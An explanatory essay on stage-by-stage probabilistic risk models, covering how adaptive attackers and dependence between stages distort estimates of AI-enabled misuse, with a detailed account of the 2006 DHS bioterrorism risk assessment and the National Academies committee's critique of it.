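# Fixed Stage Probabilities and Adaptive Attackers in Estimates of AI-Enabled Misuse

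## How stage-by-stage risk models work

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating the risk of rare, serious events. An analyst lists the sequences of events that could end in harm, estimates how likely and how harmful each would be, and combines the results. Engineers developed the method for missiles and nuclear reactors. Government analysts later applied it to terrorism, and researchers now use versions of it to estimate how much artificial intelligence (AI) increases the risk of biological attacks and cyberattacks.

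Analysts who apply PRA to an attack divide it into stages that the attacker must pass. A path is a complete sequence of stages, from the decision to attack to the harm. Analysts assign each stage a probability and multiply the probabilities along the path. These are fixed stage probabilities if analysts set them in advance and do not adjust them when defences or attackers change. Fixed probabilities are reasonable for a pump, whose failures do not depend on what the safety analysis found. An adaptive attacker, however, chooses or changes plans in light of defences, information and resources. The dispute is over whether models with fixed stage probabilities understate the risk from such attackers, and how AI assistance affects the answer.

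### Event trees and fault trees

Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a short history for the US nuclear regulator, reduces probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Likelihood was the hard part. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the government's Hanford reactors, proposed estimating the probability of each small malfunction in the chain leading to a disaster, then combining the estimates. Eight months later the company conceded that it could not get realistic numbers, partly because its staff had trouble imagining all the possible paths to failure.

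*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts how Bell Labs developed a better notation for the missile programme in 1962, adapting decision trees to make the first fault trees. A decision tree is a branching diagram in which a person pursuing a goal chooses some of the branches. Bell's engineers had no such person to model. Their fault tree starts from a failure and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

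The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first full-scale PRA, gives a simple example. A reactor's emergency systems need alternating current for energy and direct current for the controls. Losing either disables them, so the two causes meet at an "OR" gate and their probabilities very nearly add (0.001 and 0.001 make about 0.002). Alternating current can come from the grid or from on-site diesel generators. It is lost only if both fail, so those causes meet at an "AND" gate, where the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

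Fault trees worked well for single systems but badly for whole accidents, in which the failure of one system changes what the others have to do. So the team, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added event trees. An event tree runs forward from a starting event through branches, each with a probability. The team's tree began with a burst pipe and then branched on whether electric power, emergency cooling, the removal of radioactive material and the containment building each worked. The team used fault trees to calculate most of the branch probabilities.

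The probability of any one path through the tree is a product:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* defines the event tree using conditional probabilities, so each probability may depend on everything that came earlier on the path. Total risk is the sum, over all paths, of each path's probability times its consequence.

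Many people had asked Rasmussen's team to include sabotage, but the team left it out because it found "no convincing way" to estimate the probability of a deliberate attack on any target. Three decades later, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) included such probabilities in its 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment and credited reactor safety work as the basis of its method.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

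Security analysts often compress the whole tree into one line, which FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US emergency management agency, presents as a widely used approach:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

FEMA's *Definitions* uses "threat" in the everyday security sense of a person, thing or event with the potential to do harm. In the formula, threat must be a number. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) criticises a version in which threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the harm from a successful attack, measured in lives, money or another unit the analyst chooses. On an event tree, threat covers the branches for whether, where and how to attack. Vulnerability covers the stages the attacker must then pass, so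 for a path with three stages it is the product of three probabilities.

Some analysts replace the probability of an attack with the frequency of attacks, which gives an expected harm per year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission study illustrated this with road accidents. The United States had about 15 million in 1971, with one death per 300 accidents, or about 50,000 deaths that year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) does the same for AI misuse, multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt gets through the required steps, and the damage per success.

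The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted the three factors as a suitable framework, but it wrote risk as a *function* of them, which is a weaker claim than a product. Multiplying the factors is safe only if each one already accounts for the others. For example, threat depends on vulnerability when attackers prefer soft targets.

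These models represent the effect of AI as uplift, which is the increase in an attacker's capability, or in the resulting risk, that comes from access to AI. Murray and colleagues first estimate a baseline for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimate how each factor changes with AI. A large uplift in capability at one stage may produce only a small uplift in the resulting risk.

### Two ways for an attacker to adapt

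The 2010 edition of the Department of Homeland Security's *DHS Risk Lexicon* added the terms for adaptation "adaptive risk" and "threat shifting", along with "event tree" and "fault tree". Two kinds of adaptation matter most for stage-by-stage models.

Path switching means that an attacker moves to another path when the current one becomes harder or less attractive. In an example with two paths, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.10 on path one and 0.08 on path two. An analyst who doesn't know which path the attacker prefers fixes the choice at 50/50 and gets a risk of 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.09 per attempt. If a defence then cuts the probability of success on path one to 0.01, the same calculation gives 0.045, so the defence appears to halve the risk.

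An attacker who always takes the better path has a 0.10 chance of success before the defence is added. Afterwards, the attacker switches to path two and has a 0.08 chance.

| How the attacker chooses | Before the defence | After the defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 50/50 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 50% |
| Fixed on path one | 0.10 | 0.01 | 90% |
| Always the better path | 0.10 | 0.08 | 20% |

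The middle row is the most accurate model of the attacker *before* the defence goes in, but it gives the worst forecast of the defence's effect. The analyst needed to know what attackers would do next, so better intelligence about their current preferences would not have helped. Once path one's probability of success has fallen below 0.08, making that path harder does not further reduce the risk from this attacker, though both fixed models still predict a benefit from the extra spending.

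The example generously assumes that the attacker knows which path is better, can use either, can switch freely and cares only about success. An attacker whose skills suit only one path, or who is wrong about the other, will behave more like the attacker in one of the fixed rows.

The other kind of adaptation is targeted investment, in which the attacker keeps the same path but puts money, time or help into the stage that most limits success, raising its probability. Suppose a path has three stages with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The chance of getting through all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Doubling the weakest stage's probability to 0.2 doubles the overall chance to 0.162, while raising one of the 0.9 stages to 1.0 increases it only to 0.09.

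Both changes add 0.1 to a stage's probability, but the one at the weak stage raises the total nine times as much. Perfecting both strong stages would only bring the total to 0.10, whereas the weak stage could in principle improve tenfold. The same stage uplift can therefore produce very different risk uplifts. An AI system hardly changes the risk if it perfects something the attacker could nearly always do already, but modest help at the bottleneck changes it a lot. Murray and colleagues apply the same reasoning to defense and suggest aiming safeguards at the bottlenecks a risk model reveals.

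Multiplying fixed stage probabilities ignores how much an attacker would have to spend to improve each one. A stage may have a low probability of success because money and advice do little to raise it, in which case a rational attacker might spend elsewhere or give up. The fixed model goes wrong when the attacker can afford to raise that probability and the estimate, such as 0.1, came from people who had not yet tried to.

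### Dependence between stages

Stage-by-stage estimates can also be badly wrong when attackers do not adapt. This happens if the analyst treats dependent stages as independent and multiplies their probabilities.

Reactor engineers recognized this problem early and called it common mode failure, meaning several failures with a single cause. In the burst-pipe tree, cooling, removal of radioactive material and containment all need electricity, so they fail when the power does. The probability that all four systems fail is therefore the probability of losing power. If each system had a failure probability of 0.01 (an illustrative figure), the right answer would be one in 100, but multiplying the four probabilities as if they were independent would give one in 100 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission study warned of "serious errors" from assuming independence and devoted a substantial share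 of its effort to searching for shared causes.

The dispute over failed emergency shutdowns had a similar gap. Wellock reports that General Electric put the odds of one accident of this type below one in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the regulator's advisory committee, estimated that shutdown systems failed about once in a thousand demands, after allowing for shared causes such as an electrical fire or a common manufacturing defect. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

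An AI system that helps at several stages of an attack is a shared cause in this sense. Suppose an attack has three stages, and the analyst does not know whether the attacker's AI assistant is good or poor. The two cases are equally likely. The attacker passes each stage with probability 0.9 if the assistant is good and 0.1 if it is poor, so the average probability for each stage is 0.5. Treating the stages as independent gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 for the whole attack. The correct figure is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 0.365, almost three times as high.

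The attacker makes no choices in that example. The remedy is to use conditional probabilities: 0.5 for the first stage, 0.82 for the second given success at the first, and 0.89 for the third given success at both. The probabilities rise because each success is evidence that the assistant is good, and their product is 0.365. An analyst could do this correctly but still fix the attacker's choice of path at 50/50, or model path switching carefully but still multiply the stages as if they were independent. Dependence can also lower the result, for instance when money spent at one stage leaves less for the next.

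### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics distrust the whole procedure. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on the reference site Arbital that draws on the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that almost any event will look improbable if someone lists enough stages leading to it. Its example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had named six stages and given Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance that he would pass the remaining two, while prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

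The page traces the error to several habits. People multiply probabilities without conditioning them on the earlier stages, or they condition but update too little, because it is hard to imagine how different the world would look if four surprising things had already happened. They overlook that there may be other ways to reach a stage, or that a stage may be unnecessary. They are also reluctant to assign probabilities like 0.95. Ten stages at a cautious 0.8 multiply to about 0.11 whatever the subject, and a motivated sceptic can always lower the result by adding another stage.

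Yudkowsky advised giving up the method. The blogger jefftk disagreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had called jefftk's estimate of the chances of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) a "ridiculous and egregious" case. jefftk replied that his probabilities had been conditional all along, and that he had looked for alternative routes and found none that mattered. He granted that it is hard to condition fully on imagined surprises, and that his first version had given too much weight to catch-all "other" categories. But he argued that breaking a large uncertain question into steps makes people think the steps through, and that businesses estimating how many visitors will become customers get better results with the method than without it. He added that two bad examples do not settle whether a method helps on average.

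The reactor study is another example, and it supports jefftk's view. Before it, regulators had assumed, as a rule of thumb, that a major accident was a one-in-a-million event. The 1974 draft, which multiplied probabilities along thousands of paths, put the chance of a core meltdown far higher, at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, and traced much of the risk to small leaks and human error. The study had real flaws, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly disowned it in 1979, but Wellock credits it with identifying weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island accident that same year. Missing conditions and missing paths push an estimate down, rather than the multiplication itself, and the reactor team had spent years looking for both.

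Missing paths are easy to confuse with path switching. A tree that omits a workable path can understate the risk even if attackers choose at random. Path switching causes errors even in a tree that includes every path, because the weights on the paths stay fixed when attackers change paths.

### Four questions for a model

How much any of these errors matters depends on what the analyst wants to know. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission study made a similar point about reactors: comparing two designs generally requires errors smaller than a factor of three, while an estimate of a very small accident risk can often be off by a factor of ten and still be useful. An analyst modelling attacks may need to estimate how high the risk is, how threats rank against each other, how much a given defence would reduce the risk, and how much AI adds to it.

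The two-path example shows the difference between three of them. Against an attacker who always takes the better path, the 50/50 model gets the initial level of risk nearly right, at 0.09 instead of 0.10. It also correctly ranks path one as more dangerous before the defence and path two as more dangerous after it. But it badly overestimates the benefit of the defence, giving a reduction in risk of 0.045 when the real reduction is 0.02.

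Fixed stage probabilities can rank attack paths in the wrong order when the attacker adapts. Suppose one path has stage probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another has 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Their totals are 0.081 and 0.10, so the second path ranks higher. If the attacker can add 0.1 to the weakest stage of either path, the totals become 0.162 and 0.125, and the first path ranks higher.

The fixed model can understate or overstate the effect of AI. In the earlier example, path one has a chance of 0.10 and path two has a chance of 0.08. If AI doubles the chance on path two to 0.16, the 50/50 model shows the risk rising by 0.04, from 0.09 to 0.13. For an attacker who takes the better path, the risk rises by 0.06, from 0.10 to 0.16, so the fixed model understates the effect. If AI had instead doubled the chance on path two from 0.04 to 0.08, the fixed model would show an increase of 0.02, but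 AI would have made no difference to the adaptive attacker, who would have stayed on path one at 0.10.

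## The 2006 US bioterrorism risk assessment

In April 2004 President George W. Bush issued a directive on defence against biological weapons. Its public version, *Biodefense for the 21st Century* (White House, 2004), calls for periodic assessments of the threat to guide spending on research, planning and preparedness, and makes the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) responsible for them. DHS assigned the first assessment to Battelle, a research contractor in Ohio. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) reports that Battelle finished in nine months and that DHS sent the classified result to the White House on 31 January 2006.

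A committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the assessment at DHS's request and advised against using it for decisions. DHS wrote a long reply defending the method. Most of what outsiders know about the method comes from the review and the reply, which together describe most of how it worked.

The assessment covered 28 biological agents under the conditions DHS expected between 2006 and 2010. Battelle estimated deaths, illnesses and direct economic costs, but the main results used only deaths. The principal product was a ranking of the agents by relative risk. DHS chose that form because officials elsewhere in government had asked for groups of agents in order of priority, to help them find gaps in the country's defences and move money towards them. The main chart showed each agent as a vertical bar, with a dot for its average risk and marks for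 the 5th and 95th percentiles. DHS then used the width of the bars to judge which agents really differed in risk, and sorted them into tiers.

Battelle built the model to rank threats, but the directive called for help in deciding where to spend money. That decision depends on how much each defence would reduce the risk.

### Seventeen stages in six phases

The event tree began with a group starting work on an attack and ran forward through 17 stages, which DHS grouped into six phases. Sorted by type, they were:

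| Phase | Attacker choices | Interdiction | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Acquisition | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Production | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Transport | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attack | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Response | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All phases | 12 | 4 | 1 |

At most of these stages, the attacking group chose one of several options, and the probabilities of the options summed to 1. The authorities could stop the attack only at the four interdiction stages, one of which also covered technical failure. The probability of a path therefore combined the chance that an attacker would choose a particular set of options with the chance that an attack using them would get past the interdiction stages.

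The first stage had four branches, one for each broad type of group. Unlike the branches in later stages, each carried a rate of attempts per year instead of a probability. In *Review of BTRA Modeling*, a memorandum for the committee, the operations researcher Washburn (2008) points out that this is harmless, because the rates can be converted into a total rate and a probability for each type. For example, if one type of group starts 0.3 attacks a year and another starts 0.1, together they start 0.4 attacks a year, and any given attack has a 75% chance of coming from the first type.

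More importantly, all 17 stages were chance events. A person with a goal makes the choice at 12 of them, but the tree modeled those choices as random draws from a set of probabilities rather than as decisions. It treated the defender's actions, such as interdiction and detection, the same way. One Battelle slide described the diagram as "an event tree (decision tree)", which the National Academies committee took as a sign that Battelle had confused the two.

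For most of the attacker's choices, the probabilities depended on what had happened earlier in the path. But at two of the four interdiction stages, the chance of being caught was the same whatever the attacker had chosen before, and at a third it depended on a single earlier choice. A real group might accept a less effective plan because it was harder to notice, but in this tree such a group could gain very little by being discreet after the acquisition phase.

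### Where the probabilities came from

The probabilities came from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numbers from specialists. Most of the specialists in 2006 worked for Battelle, and a group of them agreed on a consensus figure for each branch. The original briefing slides, which DHS (2008) reproduced in the attachments to its reply, show that Battelle had meant to treat the options as a chain of yes-or-no choices. Experts would estimate how likely the attacker was to take the first option, then how likely the attacker was to take the second if not the first, and so on. They found this hard, so they gave probabilities for all the options at once and Battelle converted the answers. For example, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for four options become 0.4 for the first, 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for the second if the attacker doesn't take the first, and 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 for the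 third if the attacker takes neither of the first two.

Battelle also wanted to know how uncertain the experts were about their estimates. They rarely gave enough information to determine this, so Battelle usually chose the distribution around each estimate itself, making it as wide as it could while keeping a single peak.

The choice of agent had the most elaborate treatment. Intelligence analysts made a coarse ranking of how likely terrorists were to choose each agent, based mainly on familiarity. Battelle separately scored the agents on their properties, including lethality. It then combined the two:

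selection weight = (analysts' score)^0.6 × (properties score)^0.4

The analysts' scores counted for somewhat more than the scores on properties. An agent with twice another's score from the analysts but half its score on properties would get 2^0.6 × 0.5^0.4 ≈ 1.15 times the weight.

Washburn worried that an analyst who already knew how lethal the agents were would presumably have taken that into account, and that the formula then counted it again. Another worry was that the question asked for an "input regarding known preferences of terrorists", which left it unclear whether the answer was supposed to be a probability.

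The tree also had too many branches for experts to assess each one separately. With four types of group and eight types of target, it had 32 points at which an attacker might choose among 28 agents, or 896 branches. Battelle instead gave each agent one score, set it to zero wherever the combination made no sense, and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. Washburn noted that the result need not match what the experts had said. For example, an expert might think that two agents each have a 50% chance of selection when there are two equally likely targets. If the first agent works only against the first target, this method gives it a 50% chance there and zero at the other target, or 25% overall instead of 50%.

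The ranking depended heavily on the selection probabilities. An agent's risk was its selection probability times the harm expected from its use, so a mistake about how likely attackers were to choose it directly affected its place on the chart. According to the National Academies, the three agents most likely to be chosen accounted for about 80% of the total selection probability.

### Five hundred trees per agent

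The experts were unsure of their probabilities, so Battelle treated each probability as a range of possible values. It drew one value for every branch to make a complete tree, and repeated this 500 times for each agent. It used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into 500 equally likely slices and draws from each slice once, so that the draws cover the range evenly.

Wilson and Pollock's *Computational Example Illustrating the Replacement of a Joint Distribution of Arc Probabilities* describes how Battelle calculated the risk curves for each agent. Battelle multiplied the probabilities along every path in each of the 500 trees. It ran separate simulations of the consequences, with 1,000 draws for each distribution of possible deaths, and weighted those distributions by the path probabilities. This produced 500 risk curves per agent, and the main chart shows their averages and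 percentiles.

Their worked example has two stages with two options each, hence four paths. On average the attacker takes the first option at the first stage half the time. The next choice splits 80/20 after one option and 60/40 after the other. The four paths then have probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. With average consequences of 4,000, 4,500, 5,000 and 5,500, the expected consequence is

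0.4 × 4,000 + 0.1 × 4,500 + 0.3 × 5,000 + 0.2 × 5,500 = 4,650

Wilson and Pollock computed the full risk distribution with Battelle's procedure, with a longer brute-force simulation, and with two shortcuts that used only the average probability at each branch. All four gave nearly the same curve, because each branch probability enters a path only once and Battelle drew the probabilities at different branches independently. Under those conditions, averaging before multiplying gives the same answer as averaging afterwards. The committee concluded that the 500 trees were unnecessary. DHS kept them because decision-makers needed to see how uncertain the ranking was. That seems a fair reason to draw the trees, though drawing them doesn't change the average.

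The attacker's choice probabilities varied across the 500 trees because the experts were uncertain about them, not because attackers were responding to defences. The trees therefore did not represent 500 different attacker strategies. Drawing each probability independently also left out shared causes. A group that is more careful than anyone expected should do better at several interdiction stages at once, and drawing more trees in the same way would not capture this.

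Battelle ran each agent separately, as if the attacker were certain to use it, then merged the 28 sets of results using the selection probabilities. The model excluded attacks with more than one agent. Merging the results this way is valid if the target probabilities in each run are adjusted for the agent, because the tree placed the choice of target before the choice of agent. In the example with two targets, the first target is certain if the attacker chose the first agent, and the second target is twice as likely as the first if the attacker chose the second agent. Washburn could not tell from the documentation whether Battelle had made this adjustment correctly, or at all.

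### The scale of the tree

The National Academies estimated that there could theoretically be up to 350 million paths per agent, built from as few as 5,448 distinct probabilities. That count includes an eighteenth stage, with ten levels of consequence, that the committee added to the diagram. Without that stage, the figure is about 36 million, which is consistent with the "more than 35 million" on Battelle's slides.

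Many paths ended early, through interdiction or because a combination was impossible. The committee found that the reported trees had between 1,184 and 192,928 scenarios. But Battelle's slides show about 870,000 scenarios for one agent, even after removing those that ended in interdiction or had zero probability. Presumably the two counts define a scenario differently.

Once the attacker had chosen an agent, a typical scenario had a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰, and typical consequences were tens of thousands of deaths or more. At 30,000 deaths, such a scenario adds 0.000003 expected deaths to the agent's total. Dividing a choice into finer options makes each path less probable without making an attack less likely, provided the analyst adds up all the paths. A probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰ is therefore not evidence of the multiple-stage fallacy.

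The assessment had too many paths for anyone to check by eye. It used thousands of elicited numbers, and a reader of the final chart had no practical way to see which of them accounted for a particular agent's high ranking.

### Where the attacker stands still

If scientists discovered that one agent was far more harmful than anyone had thought, analysts would update the consequence model and the agent would move up the ranking. But as the National Academies committee observed, the tree's probabilities for the choices made by the attacker and the United States would all stay the same.

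Suppose an attacker chooses between two options with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and each option is expected to kill 100 people. A discovery then raises the second option's expected deaths to 1,000. The fixed model gives 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 370 expected deaths. That may be about right if the attacker never hears of the discovery, but an attacker who learns of it and wants to kill as many people as possible would choose the second option, so the right answer would be 1,000. The model cannot distinguish these cases because what attackers know is not one of its inputs.

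DHS (2008) says in the main text of its reply that intelligence analysts did discuss terrorists' objectives and consider possible consequences before giving their judgements, and the formula for choosing an agent included lethality. An expert can take a good deal of strategy into account when giving a single probability. But the experts did this thinking once, at the elicitation, and the computation could not repeat it, so someone would have had to go back to them when circumstances changed.

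The same limitation affected estimates of how much improved defences would reduce the risk. Battelle ran some variations in which interdiction or medical treatment improved, and others in which the attacker's choices were different. But the model had no rule connecting the two, so better interdiction on one path did not make attackers any more likely to take another. The 50/50 model in the earlier two-path example had the same weakness. The committee's proposed replacements would compute the attacker's choices instead of asking experts for them.

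### Normalised results

Before presenting the results, Battelle divided them all by the total average risk across the 28 agents. If pᵢ is the probability that an attacker selects agent i and Cᵢ is the expected harm when that happens, then

normalised risk of agent i = pᵢCᵢ / (p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + … + p₂₈C₂₈)

Because the averages now sum to 1, the chart shows each agent's share of the risk but not how large the total risk is. The committee imagined a programme of cheap alarms, public sheltering and rapid quarantine that cut the expected consequences of every attack to a third. Each agent's risk and the total would fall by the same factor, so the chart would not change. It would also stay the same if the harm from every agent doubled.

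Defences that work against only one agent do change the chart, but not always helpfully. With three agents and invented figures:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths at first | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Share of risk | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Expected deaths after a threefold cut for all | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Share of risk | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Expected deaths after a defence against agent 1 only | 1 | 3 | 1 |
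| Share of risk | 20% | 60% | 20% |

In the last case, agent 2's share doubles although it is no more dangerous than before. Someone who saw only the shares might think attackers had switched to it. Switching would also raise its share, so readers cannot tell from the normalised chart whether it happened.

DHS divided the figures by their total because the absolute numbers were very uncertain, and White House and DHS officials had told the committee that they wanted relative risk. DHS also said that the step would be trivial to undo. The committee complained that the assessment never printed the total, so only DHS could recover the original figures.

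To draw the error bars, Battelle divided each agent's 95th percentile by the average total risk, so a bar could in principle rise above 1, which would mean that one agent accounted for more than all the risk. For the 2008 assessment, DHS calculated each agent's share separately within each sampled tree, as committee member Stephen Pollock had suggested. This kept the shares below 1 but still did not show the size of the risk.

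### The formula for repeated attacks

One attacker choice near the end of the tree was whether to attack once or to keep going until stopped. For groups that kept going, Battelle multiplied the risk by the expected number of attacks. Call c the continuation probability, meaning the chance that each further attack evades interdiction. After a first success, the expected number of further successes is c + c² + c³ + …, which sums to c/(1 − c). Adding the first attack gives

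expected attacks = 1 + c/(1 − c) = 1/(1 − c)

The 2006 report instead printed 1 + c/(1 + c)². The committee showed that this was wrong by setting c to 1. An attacker whom nobody can stop should continue attacking forever, but the printed formula gives 1.25 attacks. Battelle then supplied a revision, 1 + c/(1 − c)², which overestimates the number of attacks.

The committee illustrated the error with c = 0.9, a value that it said did not come from the assessment. DHS later gave the average values that the assessment had used, which were 0.64 and 0.56, depending on an earlier choice by the attacker.

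| Formula | c = 0.9 (illustration) | c = 0.64 (used) | c = 0.56 (used) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1 + c/(1 + c)² | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| Revision, 1 + c/(1 − c)² | 91 | 5.94 | 3.89 |
| Committee's correction, 1/(1 − c) | 10 | 2.78 | 2.27 |

At a value of 0.9, the original formula is too low by a factor of eight and the revised formula is too high by a factor of nine. DHS replied that the original was a misprint that Battelle had never used in a calculation. It accepted that the revised formula, which the software used, was wrong. At the values actually used, the revised formula overstated the number of attacks by a factor of 2.1 or 1.7.

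DHS added that the mistake did not affect the published results, because it multiplied every agent's risk by the same factor, which normalising removed. This is probably close to true but may not be exact. The probability of choosing repeated attacks depended on the type of group, groups differed in their targets, and targets affected the choice of agent. The mistake would therefore have inflated the risk of an agent favoured by groups that attack repeatedly more than that of an agent favoured by groups that attack once. The distortion between any two agents could not have exceeded a factor of about two, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in the ranking.

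The committee's deeper objection was that all the probabilities in the tree would change after any detected attack, whether or not it succeeded. Correcting the algebra would not fix this. Battelle had accounted for part of the change by multiplying the chance of evading each of three interdiction stages by 0.9 after a first attack, which lowered the chance of evading all three to about 73% of its earlier value. The model therefore included some learning by the defender but none by the attacker, who followed the same path in each further attack.

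## The dispute over the 2006 assessment

In both its interim and final reports, the National Research Council's committee made the central criticism that fixed probabilities cannot represent an attacker who reacts. In the interim report, it encouraged DHS to build on the method. In the final report, published in September 2008, it told DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the deficiencies. DHS accepted that its treatment of attackers needed improving, but disagreed with the committee mainly over whether that was a reason to stop using the results.

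### The interim report

The committee had 13 members, including its chairman, Gregory Parnell of the US Military Academy. It first met on 28 and 29 August 2006, when DHS and Battelle briefed it on the method. It did not get the written assessment in time for the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007), so it based the report entirely on that meeting.

The committee called the DHS method a logical extension of earlier work on natural and technological hazards and mostly consistent with accepted practice in nuclear and chemical safety. It thought the event tree was reasonably complete. The interim report described the current methodology as "adequate but incomplete", a phrase that DHS later quoted back at the committee.

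The committee wrote that static probabilities may suit nuclear reactors, but that the assessment did not account for attackers, who change their plans in response to defences and to what they learn while preparing. It suggested several additions, including decision trees, attacker-defender studies and red teams (people who play the attacker's part in an exercise). It wrote in some places of complementing the elicited probabilities and in others of replacing them.

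The committee also complained that officials could not use the model to compare ways of spending money. The software allowed changes in assumptions, but only through an analyst and after a significant delay. The committee asked DHS to state the long-term purpose of the assessment, improve its analysis of intelligent adversaries and put more emphasis on managing risk. It also encouraged DHS to keep building on the work already done.

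### The committee's argument

The final report, *A Call for Change*, made 13 recommendations. The second contains the argument about attackers, which has three premises.

The first is about how attackers behave. The National Research Council's *Summary* describes a terrorist as "prospective", constantly adjusting tactics to exploit any evident weakness in the defences.

The second is about the model, whose probabilities the committee called "retrospective". In an event tree, the probability of a choice at the fourth stage can depend on what happened at the first three. But an attacker who plans ahead also considers the fifteenth stage when making the fourth choice, and has some idea of how much harm each option would do if everything worked. The tree could not use that information about later stages to set the probabilities of earlier choices.

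The third premise concerns the experts, who could in principle work through the whole plan in their heads and report the result as a probability. The National Academies committee allowed for this in its chapter on the method, but wrote that the experts would have to understand the alternatives and outcomes and analyse the entire decision process. It thought this would be very difficult for such a complex decision, and saw no evidence that anyone had done it.

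It concluded that the analysis should calculate the probability of an attacker's choice rather than take it as an input. Experts would still supply facts about threats, resources and technology, and a model would calculate what an attacker with those resources would do.

The committee objected to the *exclusive* use of expert probabilities for attackers' decisions, and it recommended models of intelligent adversaries "in addition to using event trees". The new models would test defences against hypothetical attackers who pursue their goals competently. The committee said this would give a conservative estimate of risk, meaning one that errs on the high side, but it did not promise a forecast. Someone who wanted a best guess about what real groups will do next year might still reasonably ask an intelligence analyst.

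In its last recommendation, the National Research Council advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the deficiencies, and asked DHS to engage an independent panel of senior technical advisers to oversee the work. It gave the same advice about the version proposed for 2008 and opposed extending the method to chemical and radioactive attacks.

### The department's reply

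DHS received a draft in January 2008 to check for classified material, but it also responded to the content. It called most of the committee's conclusions in the two reports actionable and technically supported, and said it had already carried out several of them. It objected to the final verdict, which it read as advice to discard the analysis entirely.

Its quotations come from the draft, and the committee softened some of those passages before publication. The published wording below comes from the National Research Council report's Summary and its seventh chapter, "Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment."

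| Subject | January 2008 draft, as DHS quoted it | Published report |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers in the 2006 model | "does not consider intelligent adversaries" | "does not properly model intelligent adversaries" |
| The proposed decision tree | "resolves all of the major deficiencies" | "has the potential to resolve all of the major deficiencies" |
| Grounds for the verdict | Recommendations 2, 4, 10 and 11 | The recommendations in general |
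| Attackers' choices | An output, not an input | Unchanged |
| Use in decisions | Not until DHS corrects the deficiencies | Unchanged |

DHS therefore had a good case against two sentences that the committee later weakened, but the central argument and the verdict did not change. The committee also wrote in the published chapter that DHS could keep much of its work on dividing attacks into stages, assessing probabilities and modelling consequences, which undercuts the claim that the committee wanted to discard everything.

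A disputed sentence stayed in the committee's report, saying that the probabilities of terrorist decisions were "independent of the potential consequences of the attack". DHS replied that this was wrong. DHS was right about how people arrived at the numbers, and the sentence is true only of the computation.

DHS's main defence was that the analysts had already discussed terrorists' goals and decision processes before giving their probabilities. They also had evidence, though incomplete, about what real groups had done. When DHS explained this at a meeting in February 2007, committee member Stephen Pollock agreed that an analyst could well have combined all this information into one overall probability. DHS complained that the final report omitted his view.

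Pollock's point is compatible with the committee's third premise, which concerns whether the experts actually did this, and for how much of the tree. The defence is strongest for the choice of agent, which intelligence analysts had ranked. It is weaker for the many later choices, because most of the experts worked for Battelle and gave their answers one stage at a time.

Alongside the event tree, DHS had run a simpler multi-criteria decision analysis, which scores options on several attributes and combines the scores. This analysis took up 58 pages of the 2006 report, but the committee discussed it in three sentences. DHS said that the analysis confirmed 75% to 80% of the PRA's priorities.

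The check on the main result seems to have received too little attention, and the agreement between the two methods is some evidence that the ranking did not depend on the details of the tree. DHS did not explain what it counted as a confirmed priority. If it was counting agents, the methods disagreed on six or seven of the 28. More importantly, two methods can agree about current priorities and both be wrong about what happens after a new defence. A scoring system would test the committee's criticism only if its scores changed when defences did, and DHS did not say that they did.

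DHS also commissioned Barry Ezell, an Army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt of the University of Southern California to review the literature and poll seven prominent specialists in risk and decision analysis. In a letter and technical note that DHS attached to its reply, Ezell and von Winterfeldt reported that five of the seven agreed that PRA and event trees are useful for analysing terrorism risk. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about using PRA exclusively and wanted to supplement it with other methods.

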